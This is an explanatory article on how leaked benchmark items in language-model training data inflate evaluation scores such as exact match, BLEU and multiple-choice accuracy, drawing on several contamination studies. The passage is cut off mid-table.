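# How Test-Set Contamination Distorts Accuracy, Calibration, Fairness and Robustness Metrics for Language Models

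## What do the standard automatic metrics measure, and what counts as contamination?

Test-set contamination occurs when a language model's training data contains questions from a test later used to evaluate it, or close equivalents of those questions. Training on these questions may raise the model's score above what its ability warrants, making comparisons with other models misleading.

A benchmark consists of a set of test items, usually questions with reference answers, and a metric, which is a rule for turning the model's responses into a number. *BetterBench* (2024) adds a social condition to the definition: researchers must have taken up the combination as a shared way to compare methods. To run a benchmark, an evaluator puts each item to the model, records the response, scores it and averages the scores. The evaluation is automatic when no person judges the individual answers. That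 is the definition in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union. It covers a program that compares two strings as well as a second language model that acts as the judge. (A judge can have seen the test too, which raises separate problems.)

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models*, sorted the common automatic metrics into four families.

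| Family | What it measures | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the answers are right, or how closely they match a reference text | Exact match, quasi-exact match, F1, ROUGE |
| Calibration | How well the model's confidence agrees with how often it is right | Expected calibration error, area under the curve of accuracy against coverage |
| Fairness | Whether the model treats groups of people, such as men and women, alike | Demographic parity difference, equalized odds difference |
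| Robustness | How well performance holds up when someone alters the input or the prompt | Attack success rate, performance drop rate |

Exact match is the simplest of these metrics. It scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores across the benchmark. Most of the other metrics also use whether answers are right or wrong. Calibration metrics compare correctness with the model's confidence, equalized odds compares it between groups, and robustness metrics measure how it changes under an attack. A leak that changes some answers can therefore affect accuracy, calibration, fairness and robustness metrics, though in different ways.

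In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Leaderboards usually report benchmark accuracy, though their readers mostly want to know generalized accuracy. Inferring one from the other assumes that the model handles the benchmark's questions as it would handle similar questions, and contamination breaks that assumption.

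### What leaks, in what form, and at what stage

A training corpus may contain a test question, its answer, or both. Researchers disagree about whether a question without its answer counts as contamination. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as any leakage of information that gives a signal for the correct label of at least one test item, which excludes questions without answers. They class training on such questions as transductive learning, an old technique in which a model trains on unlabelled test inputs, though they expect it to improve scores somewhat by familiarising the model with the subject matter.

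Measurements on question-only leaks are hard to interpret. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) divided several benchmarks into items with no match in the training data, items whose question alone had leaked, and items whose question and answer had both leaked. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 46.5% on the clean items, 36.2% on the question-only leaks and 46.9% on the full leaks. Exposure to a question is unlikely to lower a model's score by ten points. More likely, the question-only group happens to contain harder questions. Every comparison of this kind has this problem because the groups contain different questions. Later sections use the wider, more practical definition of a leaked item as a test question that appeared in the model's training data, with or without its answer.

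How much a leak of only the answers reveals depends on the task. A list of zeros and ones from a classification test carries no information without the inputs, but a reference summary carries some even without the document. Yet when Palavalli and her coauthors trained GPT-2 Large, a small, older model, on the reference summaries alone, it scored below a baseline that had never seen them on all three summarization datasets.

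Leaks also vary in form, and Braun (2026) lists four in *Excess Separability*: the item verbatim, a paraphrase of it, the source document behind it, and a later discussion of the benchmark. For the item "In which year did the Suez Canal open?", a verbatim leak is that sentence with its answer, 1869. A paraphrase might be "When could ships first sail through the Suez Canal?" The source document would be the encyclopedia article where the question writer found the date, and the discussion might be a forum thread about whether the answer key is right.

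Paraphrased test items are hard to remove from a corpus because cleaning mostly means searching for matching strings. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, define a semantic duplicate as a training example that has the same logical core as a test item but different wording, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Training on such examples is soft contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that solution fragments, distilled samples (text generated by another model) and synthetic data can also survive the removal of exact copies. In the 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that rephrased questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, remained in its corpus after filtering with several methods, along with official solutions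 and answers written by models.

Source documents are the most debatable entry on Braun's list. A model that learned the date of the canal from an encyclopedia has the knowledge that the item tests, and Palavalli and her coauthors accept that a test of world knowledge presupposes such learning. The same exposure is more troubling in a test of reading comprehension, where the model should take the answer from the passage. Searching the corpus therefore can't establish whether a source document contaminates a benchmark, because that depends on the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

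Training also runs in stages, and a leak can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. In fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce the responses in a smaller collection of prompts and responses. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that both stages raise the probability the model assigns to its training text. A leaked item therefore tends to leave a trace, because the model assigns its wording an unusually high probability.

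In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions to a problem and receives a reward, often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and training strengthens whatever reasoning earned the reward. *LaRA* (2026) defines contamination at this stage as the inclusion of benchmark items in the reinforcement-learning data. When the reward comes from checking the final answer, the correct answer influences training even if the model never reads it as text. Such contamination mostly lacks the usual statistical trace, and Tao and colleagues found that existing detectors did little better than guessing. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, verbatim in the reinforcement-learning data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers report ZebraLogic scores. The developers have since corrected the error.

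### Memorizing an item and exploiting it

A leaked item changes a score only if the model uses what it stored. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) measured storage and use separately. They tested BERT, an early language model that learns by filling in masked words, on SST-5, a dataset of sentences labelled on a five-point sentiment scale. They randomly split the test items into two groups of 1,000, mixed one group and its labels with Wikipedia text in the pretraining corpus, and left the other out. After pretraining, they fine-tuned the model on the task's ordinary training set and tested it on both groups.

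They measure memorization before fine-tuning. The model fills in the masked label in a test sentence, and memorization is its accuracy on seen items minus its accuracy on unseen ones. Exploitation is the same difference measured on the task itself after fine-tuning. Because they chose at random which items went into the corpus, a consistent gap between the groups must come from exposure.

With 200 copies of the leaked data in a small corpus, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in a corpus of 600 million Wikipedia tokens (a token is a word or part of one), memorization was 15 points and exploitation less than 1. The second model had demonstrably stored test labels, but its test score hardly changed. When the leaked data came early in pretraining, exploitation rose as high as 17 points and exceeded measured memorization, so Magar and Schwartz suggested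 that the fill-in task misses some of what the model retains.

These models are small by present standards, and BERT is fine-tuned on the specific task before a test, which current chat models usually are not. Magar and Schwartz suspected that GPT-type models would exploit leaks more, since other researchers had found that such models memorize far more of their training data. The distinction between exposure, memorization and exploitation applies to any model. Finding a test item in a corpus shows exposure, and getting the model to recite it shows memorization. Only a difference in the model's answers shows exploitation, which is the part that affects the metric.

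### The mixture formula

If a share f of a benchmark's items leaked, the reported accuracy is a weighted average:

observed accuracy = f × accuracy on leaked items + (1 − f) × accuracy on unseen items

This is arithmetic and holds for any way of dividing a test in two. Subtracting the accuracy on unseen items from both sides gives

observed accuracy − accuracy on unseen items = f × (accuracy on leaked items − accuracy on unseen items)

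When the leak is random, the bracketed term on the right is what Magar and Schwartz call exploitation. If 30% of the items leaked, an exploitation of 1 point would raise the score by 0.3 points, and an exploitation of 40 points would raise it by 12.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 300 of which leaked into the training data with their answers. The model gets 60% of the unseen questions right and all of the leaked ones, so it answers 420 + 300 = 720 questions correctly, for an observed score of 72%. If the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, the model would have got 180 of them right without the leak, for a total of 600 and a clean score of 60%. The leak turned 120 wrong answers into right ones. These inputs are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, and perfect recall of every leaked answer is an extreme case. Later sections cover how the same leak affects calibration, fairness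 and robustness.

The clean score is what the same model would have scored had no test item leaked. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, came close to observing it by using pairs of models trained in the same way, except that one model's corpus included copies of test items. The other model's score stands in for the clean score. Without such a pair, an evaluator has to estimate the clean score from the unseen items, and that estimate depends on two conditions.

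One assumption is that the leak had nothing to do with difficulty. If the observed score is still 72% and accuracy on unseen items is still 60%, but the leaked questions were hard ones, of which the model would otherwise have solved 40%, the clean score is 54%. If they were easy ones, of which it would have solved 90%, the clean score is 69%. If the model would have solved none or all of the 300 leaked questions, the clean score is 42% or 72%. Even exact accuracies on both groups therefore leave a range of 30 points. Wei and colleagues simulated this using real model outputs, drawing tests of 500 items of which 30% had leaked. Dropping the leaked items recovered the clean score when the leak was random, but not when the hard items had leaked.

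The other condition is that training on leaked items does not affect performance on the unseen ones. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of ZebraLogic, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points on that half and by 6.5 points on the other. In the running example, a spillover of 6.5 points would put the clean score at 53.5%. Some of that gain may come from the quality of the worked solutions rather than the test items. Spiesberger and colleagues also found that gains of this kind mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' view that spillover is ordinary generalization and needs no correction. For ZebraLogic, however, the comparison test consisted of science questions, which are a loose match. If the clean score means the score with no leak at all, spillover is part of the inflation.

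Evaluators can measure a counterpart to the left-hand side of the second formula, which Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) call the estimated performance gain in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. It is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items that a search of the training corpus marks as clean. The estimated gain is 12 points in the running example and in every variation above, although the true inflation ranges from 0 to 30 points.

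Even f is uncertain. Singh and colleagues point out that there is no agreed rule for how much of an item must appear in the corpus before it counts as leaked, so the share depends on the threshold the analyst picks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models, estimates that 52% of Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, had similar text in the training data, with virtually no effect on the score. The models may have stored those items without exploiting them, many of the matches may not have given the answer away, or the matched items may have been harder than the rest. The estimate alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

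### Why the score does not show the leak

A score of 72% on 1,000 questions means 720 correct answers. A model with no leaked items that can solve 72% of such questions gets this score, and so does the model in the running example. The individual results are no more informative than the total, since a recalled answer and a worked-out answer both count as 1. Magar and Schwartz could compute exploitation only because they chose which items to leak. An evaluator who has only the score doesn't know which items leaked, and the exact-match formula doesn't take that information into account. The metrics in the other families also summarize answers without recording how the model arrived at them.

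Exact match compares only the final answer with the reference, so it gives full marks to a correct answer even when the model's working doesn't support it. One item in Anthropic's system card asks for m + n, where m/n is a probability in lowest terms. In its written working, Claude Opus 4.5 subtracted the empty set a second time and arrived at 27,903/32,768. It wrote down the sum of those two numbers, 60,671, but then gave its result as 237, which is correct. Anthropic's staff read the working and took this as a sign of memorization.

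## How does a leaked test item raise exact match and other correctness scores?

A leaked item raises a correctness score when the model reproduces enough of the memorized answer to be marked correct. Depending on the item, the model may need to favor one option out of four, produce a single word, or reproduce several hundred tokens of worked mathematics.

### Five metrics and one question

Strict exact match marks a correct answer wrong if it differs from the reference by even a capital letter or a full stop. Quasi-exact match first normalizes both strings, usually by lowercasing them and removing punctuation and articles. The term "exact match" is sometimes used for the normalized version too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes exact match as including this normalization.

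F1 gives partial credit. Chang and colleagues define it for classifiers that sort cases into two classes, but question-answering benchmarks apply the same formula to words. Precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a question has several reference answers, evaluators usually keep the highest F1. *LitSeg* (2026), a paper on retrieving passages from literary texts, does this.

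ROUGE is the usual metric for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the words that the summary shares with the reference, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *SCROLLS* (2022), a benchmark of tasks on long documents, takes the geometric mean of all three. BLEU, the traditional metric for translation, measures the share of the answer's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of those four shares, lowered if the answer is shorter than the reference. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set and report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

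Suppose the question is "When did the Suez Canal open?" and the reference is "It opened on 17 November 1869". One model swaps two digits and answers "It opened on 17 November 1896". Another answers "1869".

| Metric | "It opened on 17 November 1896" | "1869" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Quasi-exact match | 0 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.29 |
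| BLEU | 0.76 | 0 |

Five of the first answer's six words match, which gives an F1 of 5/6. Four of its five two-word sequences, three of its four three-word sequences and two of its three four-word sequences also match. The product of these four shares is 1/3, and its fourth root is 0.76.

The wrong answer scores higher than the right one on every metric that gives partial credit. Benchmark designers can avoid this by keeping references short, but they can't do that for summaries or translations. A model that has memorized the reference scores 1 on every row. The formulas therefore imply that, with a sensible reference, a leak can raise exact match only on items the model would otherwise get wrong. It can also raise F1, ROUGE and BLEU on items the model already answers correctly in its own words.

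### Choosing an answer and writing one

In many multiple-choice benchmarks, the evaluator reads off the probability that the model assigns to each listed option instead of having it write an answer. The evaluator then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1 and takes the most probable option as the model's choice (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). Accuracy is 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise.

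Suppose the model gives the four options probabilities of 2.0%, 1.8%, 0.7% and 0.5%, with the remaining 95% on text that isn't an option. The second option is correct but the first is more probable, so the model scores 0. If exposure to the item raises the correct option's probability by just 0.3 percentage points, to 2.1%, the model scores 1. Small changes like this flip the score on items where the model was already nearly undecided.

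A written solution is harder to recall than a multiple-choice answer. If the model samples each token from its predicted probabilities, the chance of reproducing a memorized text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. At 99% per token, the model reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 500-token solution less than 1% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it reproduces the 500-token solution 61% of the time. Evaluators often use greedy decoding instead, in which the model always writes the most probable next token. Each memorized token then only has to be slightly more probable than the alternatives, as in multiple choice, but this must hold for hundreds of tokens in a row, and one wrong token can cause further errors in the rest of the text.

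### Copies of MATH in pretraining

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how many copies of a test set the training data must contain for such recall. They used MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Its test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens. They trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set into the web text. The copies replaced other text to keep the total amount of training the same. They scored the models with Math Verify, a program that checks whether the final answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference.

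With up to about 10 copies, the models scored near the uncontaminated baseline, which is close to zero for models this size. Near 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so 100 copies made up roughly 2% of its training data and 3,162 copies roughly 64%. An accidental leak would not reach that scale, so the top of the range is useful mainly for showing what complete memorization looks like.

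To test whether the models had learned any mathematics, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded some problems without changing the numbers, and changed only the numbers in others. In both cases, scores fell to at most 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000, at every dose they reported. This is clear evidence that the original scores came from recall, though models this small had no mathematical ability for the leak to build on. A larger model that can solve some of the problems unaided would presumably keep that part of its score.

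The models' loss responded at much lower doses than their scores did. Loss here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each token of the reference solutions, so lower is better. For each number of copies R, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the models of different sizes:

loss = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

C is the computation spent on training, and E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computation. The fitted E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316 copies, which corresponds to the probability of a typical token rising from about 3% to about 97%. Almost all contaminated models, including those with a single copy, had a lower loss than a model trained on the clean corpus could reach with unlimited computation.

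That comparison extrapolates a curve with three free parameters from at most five model sizes, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The gap between loss and score is better supported because both are measured. One copy made the reference solutions noticeably more probable but did not make the models write correct ones. An evaluator who looks only at Math Verify would conclude that one copy had no effect.

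### More training after the leak

Schaeffer and colleagues then continued training on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new. This lowered the loss on MATH for models with little or no contamination and raised it for heavily contaminated ones, since fresh text dilutes the leak. (The next section covers dilution and forgetting at larger scales.)

Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test problems, made no difference at 10 copies, and raised the loss above 10. On problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The heavily contaminated models were therefore learning to handle new problems while forgetting the memorized ones, and the forgetting had the larger effect on test loss. In this case, a drop in test performance after fine-tuning can mean that the effect of contamination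 is fading.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, found that post-training can restore a faded advantage from light contamination. They trained existing models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on a further 25 billion tokens, the first 2 billion of which included five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (short Python programs). The contaminated models' advantage over clean ones spiked at exposure and had almost vanished by the end of this training. It returned after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data, at more than 2 points in all but one of the reported cases and up to 4 points in the smallest model.

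These results conflict less than they seem to. Schaeffer and colleagues also saw fine-tuning help in a range that includes five copies. One team measured the loss on reference solutions, while the other measured the gap in accuracy between contaminated and clean models. Kocyigit and Yildirim also started from models that could already do some of the mathematics. Their error bars leave out variation between training runs, which matters for gaps of 2 to 4 points. Still, a leak that has no visible effect on a pretrained model may affect the finished model's score.

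After fine-tuning, Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models had inflated scores only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, the contaminated models also did somewhat better on related benchmarks that had not leaked, so part of their advantage was real improvement. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the gain came from the quality of the data and the models' familiarity with the prompt format, which was the same in the leaked items and the test.

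### Temperature, length and three regimes of recall

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to their probabilities. The contaminated models' scores on MATH held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell fast. At 1,000 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of about 40, down to the level of uncontaminated models. At 10 copies or fewer, the same change only halved the score, but those scores were already tiny.

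Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy most on long solutions. At 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

Schaeffer and colleagues explain this by looking at how the loss changes within a solution. In most of their models, the loss at token t follows

loss at token t ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

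so that the model becomes surer of the memorized text the further it gets. E is the loss that never goes away, A sets how unsure the model is at the start, and α sets how quickly it gains confidence. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reproducing a whole solution of T tokens:

P(T) ≈ exp( −E × (T − 1) − A/(1 − α) × (T^(1−α) − 1) )

The outcome depends on whether the model's confidence rises faster than errors accumulate. This table uses invented parameter values to show the three cases.

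| Regime | Parameters | Chance of recalling 100 tokens | Chance of recalling 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially fast decoherence | E = 0.02, A = 0 | 14% | about 2 in a billion |
| Brittle memorization | E = 0, A = 0.05, α = 0.5 | 41% | 5% |
| Deterministic lock-in | E = 0, A = 0.5, α = 1.5 | 41% | 38% |

In the first regime, the risk of error is the same at every token, so the chance of reciting a long text correctly tends to zero. In the second, the risk shrinks as the text goes on, but too slowly to stop that chance from tending to zero. When α exceeds 1, the chance levels off at exp(−A/(α − 1)), and a model that gets the opening tokens right will probably recite the rest.

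Temperature changes the effective α to roughly α divided by the temperature. A model with an α of 0.8 is brittle at a temperature of 1 but locks in at 0.5, where its effective α is 1.6. The same memorized text can therefore produce a high score in one evaluation and a low score in another that differs only in temperature. Schaeffer and colleagues overstate the case when they call high temperature a "truth serum", because it also disrupts reasoning that doesn't rely on memorization, and their uncontaminated models were too weak to show by how much.

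The formula describes a model reciting a stored solution. A more capable model may recall only the final answer, as Claude Opus 4.5 apparently did when it wrote 237 even though its working led to a different answer. Longer solutions and higher sampling temperatures do little to prevent this kind of recall.

There is some evidence from larger models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters, on clean examples mixed with three repetitions of six complete benchmarks. The model averaged 53.3%, compared with 42.5% when it was trained on 15,000 clean examples. Its score rose from 21.7% to 40.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, but stayed at 77.5% on AMC 2023, an easier competition. Even with the whole test in its fine-tuning data, the model was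 far from perfect recall. Training on 1.2 million clean examples instead gave a higher average than training with the leaked benchmarks, at 61.2%.

### A bug in the scoring program

While running the MATH experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the benchmark's reference solutions scored only about 70%. An error in the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, caused the low score. MATH solutions mark the final answer with a typesetting command that draws a box around it. The harness removed that command before passing the answer to Math Verify, which needs it to recognize some expressions, including ordinary fractions. For example, Math Verify could not read the correct answer 9/7, so it scored 0. The developers fixed the error in version 0.4.8, in August 2025.

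The bug lowered scores, which is the opposite of what contamination does. A model that recited every solution perfectly would have scored about 70%, which a reader might have taken for a strong but believable result. Mathematics scores from affected versions may be too low, whether or not the models had seen the test.

### Leaked translations

Translation is a useful case because each test item has a source sentence and a reference translation, and either can leak alone. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. They first removed from their test sets the roughly 10% of examples that the training corpus already contained. They then continued training from saved checkpoints of the clean models with test items mixed in, under 42 conditions per model size. The conditions varied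 what leaked (source, translation or both), when it leaked, and how often (1, 10 or 100 copies). Because each contaminated model shares its early training with the clean one, a difference between them is much easier to attribute to the leak.

Leaking source sentences together with their translations consistently raised BLEU on the 2023 test sets of WMT, an annual translation competition. Scores rose by up to about 9 points in the smaller model and 30 in the larger one, and the average increase was 2.5 times as large in the larger model. Leaking only the source or only the translation had small effects, raising scores for some language pairs and lowering them for others. This is consistent with the experiment by Palavalli and her coauthors, in which leaked reference summaries did not help GPT-2. To exploit a leaked translation, a model has to connect it with the source sentence in the test.

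A model can connect a source text with its translation even when the training data doesn't mark them as a pair. When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted the two as separate texts, the inflation was smaller than with formatted pairs but larger than with the translation alone, especially if both texts fell in the same batch, the group of texts that the model processes in one training step.

Test sentences are also good training material, so a model that has seen them might translate better in general. Kocyigit and colleagues checked for this on the WMT 2024 sets, which had not leaked. With paired leaks, the gain on the 2023 sets exceeded the gain on the 2024 sets by up to 26 BLEU points, so most of the inflation was specific to the leaked sentences. With one-sided leaks, the difference was negligible. The 26-point figure is approximate because the two years' sets differ and a BLEU point doesn't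 represent the same difference in quality across the scale.

The timing of the leak mattered a good deal. When the 8-billion-parameter model saw 100 copies early in training, its German-to-English translation score spiked by about 70 BLEU points, and this gain shrank to about 40 points over the next 100,000 training steps. Late leaks caused smaller spikes but left a larger gain at the end of training. Spreading the copies evenly through training left the largest gain, without any spike. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so scattered copies are the realistic case, and studies that inject a leak in one block early on may underestimate its lasting effect.

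A model also needs some knowledge of a language before a leak can help. Kocyigit and colleagues leaked test items in Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba, languages they had otherwise deliberately left out of the training data. After 100 copies of the test items, translation from Yoruba into English scored 1.3 BLEU, against 1.4 without the leak. Among languages the models did know, the leak inflated scores more for translation out of English, where the clean models were weaker. Together, these results suggest that a leak helps most where the model can represent the material but still makes many mistakes.

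These results all come from one initialization and one data ordering per model size. Scores for single language pairs also varied between checkpoints, so the averages are more trustworthy than the extremes, including the 30-point maximum.

### BLEU against a learned metric

Leaks can also improve scores on a metric that judges meaning rather than comparing strings, as BLEU does. In an appendix, Kocyigit and colleagues repeated their main analyses with MetricX, a neural network that predicts the quality of a translation, with lower scores for better ones. As with BLEU, paired leaks improved the score in every case, but one-sided leaks did not do so consistently.

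The main difference was that the larger model's extra inflation looked smaller under MetricX. Kocyigit and colleagues attribute this to the metric's limited scale. BLEU's reliance on matching wording probably contributes too. A good translation in different words may score only moderately on BLEU, so reciting the reference adds many points, whereas the same translation would already score high on a metric based on meaning. If so, part of BLEU's 30 points reflects a change in wording more than an apparent change in quality. This is an inference from how the metrics work, and testing it would require a sentence-by-sentence comparison.

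Like exact match, a learned metric can't tell a recalled answer from a composed one.

### Paraphrases and near-equivalents

The small models trained on MATH gained nothing on reworded test problems. Spiesberger and colleagues did the reverse in their soft contamination study, training models on reworded problems and testing them on the originals.

The researchers first looked for semantic duplicates of test items in Olmo 3's training data, searching a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the data from later training. A program turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and found the training texts closest to each test item. A language model then judged which of a selection of these were true duplicates. Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best single published filter caught only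 6.5% of the duplicates.

The CodeForces figure counts items with at least one match, so even a low rate of judging errors can inflate it. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated texts would find a match for 63% of items after checking 100 candidates for each, if its errors were independent. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs to limit such errors. Their first judge also missed many real duplicates, and they searched only a fraction of the pretraining data, so they regard their estimates as lower bounds. The MBPP result is hardly in doubt, since about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates. But MBPP includes tasks such as writing a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code contains such a function. It is debatable whether learning to flatten lists from ordinary code counts as contamination or as learning to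 program.

To measure the effect on scores, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items of both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark. MuSR consists of reasoning problems set in short stories, and ZebraLogic is the set of logic puzzles from the previous section. The ranges cover different ways of producing the duplicates.

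| Benchmark and training data | Accuracy before | Seen half after | Other half after | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3%, 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 36.9% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 50.1%, 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
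| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

Training on a reworded version of the MuSR test raised scores as much as training on the test itself, and the gain was just as large on items that had no duplicate in the training data. This is a problem for the mixture formula. When a model trained on exact copies of half the test, its accuracy was 0.6 points higher on that half than on the other. An evaluator who compared the halves would estimate the inflation at 0.3 points, but the score on the whole benchmark had risen by more than 21 points.

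The results were different for the other two benchmarks. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic had almost no effect on accuracy, and the most heavily altered version lowered it by more than 8 points. Semantic duplicates of MBPP raised accuracy on both halves, but the 7-point gain on the other half is weak evidence because each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points. They also raised accuracy on the control, a second set of Python problems called HumanEval, by nearly 12 points, which looks more like a general improvement in programming than an effect of contamination. Olmo 3 had also been exposed to material from both benchmarks before the experiment began.

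Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a contamination rate closer to the one they had found in the corpus, about 4 duplicates of a given test item per 10,000 training examples. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples, including 500 semantic duplicates of items from half of MuSR. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other half was 10 to 11 points higher than in models fine-tuned only on clean examples. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

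This dose is only partly "realistic". It matches the estimated rate of duplicates per item, but that estimate comes from MBPP, and the data searched contained no natural duplicates of MuSR items. All 125 items in the seen half had four duplicates each, so MuSR problems made up 5% of the training set, and the model trained on each duplicate ten times. The clean training set had nothing resembling MuSR, so the comparison can't separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of practising an unfamiliar type of problem. Either effect still inflates the MuSR score as a measure of general reasoning.

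The results probably differ from those of the MATH experiment because the models and the kind of training were different. Schaeffer and colleagues' models could only memorize exact text, which doesn't help with a reworded problem. Olmo 3 could already solve two-thirds of MuSR, and worked solutions taught it a method that it could apply to new items.

### Which correctness metrics are most exposed

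None of these experiments measured the effect of the same leak on every metric, so a ranking of the metrics has to draw on both the experiments' results and how each metric works.

Multiple-choice accuracy should respond to the smallest leaks, since a tiny shift in probability can change an item's score from 0 to 1. Exact match on short answers should need more exposure, because the model has to produce the answer itself, even if that is only a word or a number. Long generated solutions need the most. On MATH, the small models showed almost no inflation at 10 copies and nearly complete inflation at a few hundred, so a low score there is weak evidence about whether the test leaked.

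BLEU and ROUGE can rise the most when a model recalls a leaked reference. Both give credit for partial recall, and a model that recites the reference gains points even on items it could already handle well. The 30-point inflation in translation is the largest measured example. The argument for ROUGE rests on its close resemblance to BLEU.

A metric's reliability on clean tests doesn't predict how well it resists inflation from leaked items. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* rates BLEU's agreement with human judgments as low to medium and exact match's agreement on question answering as very high. Exact match rates so highly because a matching answer is nearly always correct, and this is still true when the model has memorized the answer key.

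## Why does the same leak matter in one model and not in another?

*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which four copies of each leaked test question raised a model's accuracy on those questions by more than 15 points. The model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In another experiment, twelve copies had no measurable effect on a model with 124 million parameters that trained on about 300 tokens per parameter.

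The Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 language model, is to train on twenty tokens per parameter, which gives roughly the best model for a fixed amount of training computation. Developers now often train on far more data. Bordt and colleagues put OLMo-7B, an open model, at 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at more than ten times. Studies that stop at the Chinchilla amount may therefore overstate how much a leak affects models in actual use.

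### Leaks at the Chinchilla amount

Bordt and colleagues trained models of four sizes on web text, with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks inserted at random positions. Each inserted question appeared word for word with its correct answer 4, 12, 32 or 144 times. They held out another 10,000 questions for comparison.

| Parameters | Unseen items | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
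|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

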